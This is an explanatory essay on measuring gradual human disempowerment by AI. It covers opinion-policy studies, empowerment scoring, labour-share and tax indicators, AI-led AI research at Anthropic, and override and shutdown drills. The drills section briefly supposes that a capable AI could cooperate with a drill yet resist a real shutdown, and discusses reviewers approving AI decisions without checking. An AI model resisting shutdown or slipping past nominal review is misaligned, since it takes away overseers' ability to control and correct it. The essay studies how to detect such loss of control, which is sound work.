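For a whole country, nobody can list all the actions and outcomes. Political scientists instead compare what people say they want with what the government does. The best-known study of this kind is Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured some change in policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also scored the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They then fitted the equation

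adoption = b₀ + b₁ × (average citizens) + b₂ × (elites) + b₃ × (interest groups)

The views of average citizens predicted policy quite well when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. That coefficient fell to 0.03 when the equation also included elites and interest groups, whose coefficients were 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and many newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

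The writer Ramez Naam objected that the equation predicts almost nothing (Naam, in *Is the US an Oligarchy?*). It accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether policies change. This is a good reason not to say the rich "rule", but a factor can have a real effect even when most of the variation has other causes.

A more damaging problem is that middle-income and rich Americans mostly want the same things. Their views have a correlation of about 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their effects on policy. Bashir (2015) ran the method on simulated data and found that it could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the rich. Gilens disputed the simulations in a 2016 reply. *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?* (2026), a post on a Columbia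 University statistics blog, quotes critics who say the data cannot support headlines such as "Rich people rule!".

Both sides can accept that average citizens often get what they want. Gilens calls this "democracy by coincidence" when it happens only because the rich want the same thing. Suppose the two groups agree on 80 of 100 proposals and the government always follows the rich. Average citizens then get their way 80% of the time without having any influence. If they reversed their position on every proposal and the rich didn't, the government's decisions would stay the same and average citizens would get their way only 20% of the time.

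AI could make agreement between public opinion and policy even less informative. If voters and ministers took advice from the same AI systems, policy might match opinion almost perfectly, and an equation with separate terms for the public and the AI systems could not separate their effects. An investigator would need to find cases where public opinion changed for reasons unrelated to the AI systems' advice, then see whether policy followed. She would also have to check that officials carried out the policies the government adopted, and remember that pollsters ask only about proposals somebody has already made.

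### Adding people up

Even if researchers solved these problems and gave every person an accurate score, the sum of those scores might mean very little. If two flatmates can each set the heating whenever the other is out, each has 2 bits and the sum is 4. But the flat has only one temperature, so together they have 2.

The opposite error matters more for disempowerment. Before the tram company replaced its drivers, thirty of them could bring back an election by striking, but no driver could do it alone. If each driver's score assumes that the others stay at work, it is zero both before and after the trams become driverless, so the sum doesn't change even though the drivers have lost their power over the mayor. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that one could score groups' power to attain shared goals. That would register the loss, but the coalition problem would arise unless the model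 of human behaviour included what people expect of one another.

Even without such interactions, someone has to decide how to treat inequality. Suppose ten people have 3 bits each in one world, and in another a ruler has 40 bits and nine subjects have none. The sums are 30 and 40, so the ruler's world scores higher. Heitzig and Potham's formula for P, with ξ = 1, gives −0.32 and −3.17, so the equal world scores higher. They chose the formula to favor equality, and they want it to protect each person's last choice. With ξ = 1, however, large enough gains to two other people can outweigh one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. To rule this out when 8 billion others could gain, ξ would have to be about 33.

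The formula also gives a lower score when the population grows, even if no one loses power. A hundred people with 3 bits each score −3.64, which is worse than the ruler and his nine subjects, although each of the hundred has as much power as anyone in the equal world. Averaging over people instead of adding would fix this, but then the score would rise whenever someone with little power died.

An assistant that maximises the sum of people's empowerment scores can help some people at others' expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports a test in which an assistant maximised the sum of its user's and a bystander's empowerment. In 106 simulated layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum gave the two people equal weight,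 and the mathematics cannot determine whether that weighting is right.

### What to compare with

A loss is a difference between two situations, and the choice of the second can decide whether there was a loss at all. The bystander study defines disempowerment as

D = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

Its reference assistant acts at random. In some layouts, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant never moves the box because that wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment, presumably because a random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander loses nothing, since they would have been trapped anyway.

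The same choice arises for a society. Suppose people in the town have an average of 10 bits today and 12 in twenty years, when AI runs most things. Compared with today, they have gained 2. If they would have had 11 without AI, they have gained only 1. If they could have had 15 with AI systems they were able to replace, they have lost 3. Only the first comparison uses figures that anyone could observe, and even that one depends on the starting year. In 1900, almost no country let women vote in national elections, so a comparison with that year would make many bad futures look like progress.

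Comparing each year with the one before avoids choosing a starting year, but it could hide a slow decline. If people lost 2% of their influence every year, they would have less than half of it left after 35 years, but an estimate with a 5% error might never show a significant fall from one year to the next.

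## Early indicators researchers could track

Nobody can calculate how many bits of power a country's citizens have, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for decades. Researchers can instead track indicators, which are observable quantities that should change when human influence changes. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a list of indicators in January 2025.

For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) proposes tracking the labour share, AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount AI spends without supervision. For culture, it proposes measuring how much of the most popular content people create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, and how well AI can write persuasively or invent ideologies. For the state, the proposed indicators are the complexity of legislation,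 the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. The paper also proposes tracking AI's part in activities such as lobbying, which turn economic power into political power.

Only some of these indicators have been measured so far. Government statisticians already publish the labour share, and AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to estimate how much AI contributes to AI research. Sharma and colleagues' rates of disempowering conversations cover a small part of the cultural indicators, and studies like Gilens and Page's could show whether policy still follows public opinion. There is no agreed way to measure AI's share of GDP or its unsupervised spending. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario, not a measured outcome, and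 leave open where to set thresholds for action.

### Capability, adoption and influence

Suppose an AI model can plan deliveries as well as the three people who run a town's food depot, and the owner lets it plan them. The first fact is about capability and the second is about adoption, but neither shows that residents have lost any say over deliveries. To show that, researchers would have to see the council order a change, the depot ignore the order, and nobody able to make the depot comply.

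Firms often keep people in jobs that AI could do, so AI capability doesn't guarantee adoption. People can also keep their influence after adopting AI, since a depot's owner could automate all its planning and still reject a bad plan every week. And people could lose influence with very little adoption, for instance if a single AI system controlled all payments.

Most of the available evidence is about capability or adoption. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on more than 20 companies, where workers using AI spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The finding doesn't show whether these workers could stop the systems they supervise.

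### The labour share

The labour share should show how much the economy still depends on people's work. In the United States it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* dates the records back to 1947 and puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. The share was still falling in the third quarter, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series was 1.6% lower than a year before.

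The Commerce Department's figure is even lower. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two official figures differ partly because the bureau divides by the output of one sector, while the department divides by the income of the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues used a third source, which put the share at about 60%. Switching from their source to the Commerce Department's would therefore create a false drop of about ten percentage points.

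AI is only one possible reason for the real fall. GDN Online also mentions weaker unions, earlier automation, and the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs to cheaper countries. Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), which draws on the economist Gregory Daco, attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to a decade of automation, capital spending, and slow hiring by firms that had overhired after the pandemic. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the gains partly to AI adoption. Scheid also puts workers' average share of income since the start of 2020 at 55.5%, so most of the drop from 63.9% probably came before firms had AI agents.

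The labour share would probably change late. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can grow until shortly before they collapse. The share could also hide much of the displacement. If a firm pays 100 people 50,000 each, then replaces 90 of them with AI and raises the pay of the other ten to 500,000, its wage bill is still 5 million. Conversely, the share could fall to almost nothing in the dividend society, even though people own the firms and keep control of them.

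### Income and spending by origin

National accounts divide income mainly between labour and capital, so they count the profit of an AI-run depot as capital income, just like the profit of a car park. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a more detailed method called factor-origin accounting. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would have a record of its owner, location, tasks, energy use and output. A ledger would then divide the value of each piece of work among people, AI, robots, data and ordinary capital, in shares that add up to 100%.

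An accounting system that divides the value of each task between humans and AI could reveal replacement task by task, before it affected total wages. The system is only a design, so there is no 2026 value to report. The shares would also be hard to interpret. One method Syed and colleagues suggest is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a surveyor and an AI system produce a report worth 100, and the law requires the surveyor's signature. Neither can produce anything saleable alone, so each gets 50, even if the surveyor only signs. If parliament abolishes the signature rule, the AI system can produce the full value alone and the surveyor's share drops to zero, although the AI does the same work as before.

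The ledger would also record who contributed to the income, but not who decides how to spend it. Household spending figures don't show this either, because statisticians count groceries as a family's purchase even if an AI shopping assistant chose them. Researchers would have to ask families whether they chose their purchases and whether they could easily have chosen something else.

### Taxes on people's work

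The share of tax revenue that comes from people's work should reveal how much a government would lose if its citizens stopped working. Syed and colleagues write revenue as a sum of taxes on wages, profits and consumer spending. If W, Π and C are these three amounts and each t is a tax rate, the share is

t_W W / (t_W W + t_Π Π + t_C C).

Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 53 is wages and 47 is profits, and its consumers spend 70. With tax rates of 30% on wages, 15% on profits and 10% on spending, the government collects about 30, and 53% of that comes from wages. If wages fell to 20 and profits rose to 80, with spending unchanged, the government would collect 25, and only 24% of that would come from wages.

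But the share would also fall from 53% to 43% if the government doubled the tax on profits, even if nobody had lost a job. Researchers should therefore recalculate it with constant tax rates. They would also need to separate taxes on wages from taxes on investments. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll tax have supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in recent years, but income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. The indicator would lag, because wages have to fall first. It matters for people's influence only if governments listen more to people whose taxes they need, and the evidence for this from oil states is mixed.

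### Decisions that nobody reviews

A firm can hand over decisions long before it dismisses anyone, so the share of decisions and spending that AI controls without review should rise before jobs disappear. The closest figure for 2026 comes from OpenAI, whose agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers it could replace, and that people still decide what needs doing. The figure doesn't show how much of the agents' work people check. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking it would have about two and a half hours for each workday's worth.

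Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how well people oversee agents and can intervene in what they do, and to let outside evaluators check the figures. This would be more useful than counting approvals, because a person can approve something without examining it. EconoTimes cites an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that repeated requests for approval may make people pay less attention. If a manager gets 400 requests to approve AI spending in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, but her firm could still truthfully report that people review 100% of that spending.

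A firm could test whether a manager's review of an AI system's purchase orders works by secretly adding 50 bad orders to the queue. A manager who rejects 45 of them is making the spending decisions, while one who rejects only three is leaving those decisions to the AI system.

### Laws, courts and armed forces

Researchers could track how much states use AI to draft laws, judge cases and command troops, which should show how much a state still needs people to cooperate. This use has no agreed measure, and people don't always disclose it. In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance about stolen water meters, and told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously. A count of declared AI drafting would have missed it. The council still kept its influence, because it could have voted the text down and could repeal it later.

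The complexity of laws, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest as a sign of whether people can understand them, is also an ambiguous indicator. Human lobbyists can make a tax code complex by adding exemptions, and an AI system could write a clear law that no voter wanted. In courts, researchers could track how often human judges reverse rulings that relied on AI, but a falling rate could mean either that the AI had improved or that the judges had stopped checking.

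Military use may be the most important of these indicators and the hardest to observe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software that assigns tasks to drones, and an American strategy in which AI sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. It also notes that inspectors under a nuclear treaty could tell a banned missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring its neutrons, but that no comparable test exists for AI. Outsiders therefore can't confirm a government's claim that an officer approves every strike.

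A count of AI systems also wouldn't show how many people it would take to block an order by refusing to carry it out, which is what matters most for citizens. That number could fall from 5,000 to 50 in a single reorganisation, and the government might keep it secret.

### AI research done by AI

AI companies are likely to automate their own research before most other work, so the share of that research done by AI may be the earliest indicator. This share should show whether people still direct the development of the systems that might later replace them elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's own figure from September.

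Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models' scores on an index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

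METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of this acceleration. If the effects of the different causes are additive, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

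Outsiders can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

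Experiments can measure how much AI helps researchers without relying on people's own estimates. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to a staff survey about AI use, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. This was a pilot with a single task. Epoch AI, a research group, has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, which would make it easier to compare results from different companies.

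Even perfect figures would measure speed and division of labour, not control. An AI system could run 90% of a laboratory's experiments while human researchers chose every question and cancelled projects each week. Another system might run only 10% of the experiments but make the most important decision, such as which goals to train into the next model.

### Override and shutdown drills

The most direct way to find out whether people control a system is to have them overrule it or switch it off. An auditor could record whether the responsible institution can do this, how much it costs, and when the institution last did it.

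The council could test whether it can overrule the depot's planning system by moving Tuesday's deliveries to a neighbourhood that the system ranks last. The auditor would check that afternoon whether the change had been made, and again a month later whether it had lasted, because the system or the staff who rely on it might go back to the old plan. To test a shutdown, the depot could run without AI for two weeks while the auditor recorded how soon deliveries resumed, how many got through, and how much extra they cost.

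Suppose that in the first year's drill, deliveries resume after nine hours, at 70% of the usual volume and an extra cost of 40,000. In the next year's drill, they resume after 30 hours, at 50% of the usual volume and an extra cost of 90,000. The town passes both drills, but it is losing the practical ability to manage without the system. Researchers could therefore use rising costs to detect this loss before the town fails a drill.

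A successful drill can still mislead. The staff may have rehearsed for a date they knew in advance. The backup may run on the same AI model as the main system. A very capable AI system might cooperate with a drill but resist a real shutdown. If people failed to shut a system down 26% of the time, they would still pass ten drills in a row by luck about once in twenty attempts (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). And if only the supplier can switch the system off, a successful drill shows that the supplier, rather than the town, has control.

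Drills can also hurt people. Turning off every AI system in a hospital for a drill would be reckless, but the hospital could start with one ward on a quiet day, much as hospitals practise working without electronic records. Real disputes are better evidence than drills because somebody wants the system to win, but they may be rare.

### Reading the indicators together

| Indicator | What it observes | Latest value from 2026 | When it would move | Main way it misleads |
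|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Economy's need for workers | 52.8% in the second quarter, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Late | Has many causes besides AI |
| Income and spending by origin | Adoption | None; Syed and colleagues offer a design | Fairly early | Doing the work differs from directing the money |
| Tax from people's work | State's need for workers | None on an agreed basis | Late | Changes with tax rates |
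| Unreviewed AI decisions | Adoption | None; OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays per human workday include reviewed work | Early | People approve without looking |
| AI in laws, courts and armed forces | Adoption | None on an agreed basis | Possibly early, but secret | People hide or don't declare it |
| AI research done by AI | Capability and adoption | 26% at Anthropic, from Campbell; progress 1.9 times as fast, from Bot Mutiny | Probably first | Speed differs from control |
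| Override and shutdown drills | Influence | None on an agreed basis | Costs rise before drills fail | Drills can be too easy |

Strong evidence of lost influence would combine several indicators, because each could have another explanation. A failed drill might only show that one depot has bad software, and a low labour share might only show that people live on dividends. In a stronger case, institutions in different places would fail to overrule their AI systems on matters that both voters and officials cared about, and would have no trained staff or rival supplier to turn to. Over the same years, the labour share and the share of tax revenue that comes from work would have fallen, leaving people with less leverage to fix the problem. Researchers would then have to check whether some humans could still overrule the systems. If so, most people would have lost influence, but humanity as a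 whole would not have.

If people had recently reversed an important decision, as voters did when they stopped the dam in the country with tested delegation, that would be strong evidence that they still had influence. It would also be reassuring if the cost of shutting down AI systems stayed level or fell as AI use grew.

Current data show that AI is becoming more capable, that AI companies are handing it more work, and that American workers receive a record low share of income, mostly for reasons that predate these changes in AI. Both an ordinary wave of automation and the early years of gradual disempowerment would look much like this. The data don't show whether people can still overrule AI systems. Finding out would take drills or real disputes in important institutions.

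### False alarms and late alarms

Any threshold for action will produce false alarms, especially when loss of control is rare. Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 institutions, 20 of which can no longer overrule their AI systems. An indicator that flags 90% of those 20 and 10% of the others would flag 18 + 98 = 116 institutions, so about five in six alarms would be false. If the regulator then ordered a drill at each flagged institution, and 90% of those that had lost control failed it, against 5% of the rest, about 16 real cases and 5 false alarms would remain. It therefore makes sense to use a cheap indicator to decide where to hold drills, and to save expensive measures for institutions that fail them.

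Waiting for clear statistics could take too long. If AI lowered the labour share by 0.3 percentage points a year, and other causes often moved it by two points, AI's effect would take about seven years to stand out. AI research may change much faster. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. These measurements are too uncertain to show whether the factor is above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had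 already crossed its early warning threshold.

A precaution that costs c and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking, even without certainty, if the chance of that loss is greater than c/L. For example, keeping three trained planners at the depot might cost 150,000 a year. If losing control of the depot without them would cost the town 10 million, keeping them is worthwhile once the yearly chance of that loss exceeds 1.5%.

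This reasoning can justify too much, because anyone who imagines a large enough loss can defend almost any restriction. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that limits on AI often mean giving up something valuable, and that the incentive to evade them grows with the sacrifice. That is a reason to begin with measures that are useful anyway and easy to reverse, such as drills and spare staff. The town can dismiss its planners in a month if the danger turns out to be small, but if it dismisses them now and the danger turns out to be real, it will have three weeks' food in the depot and need two years to train new planners.
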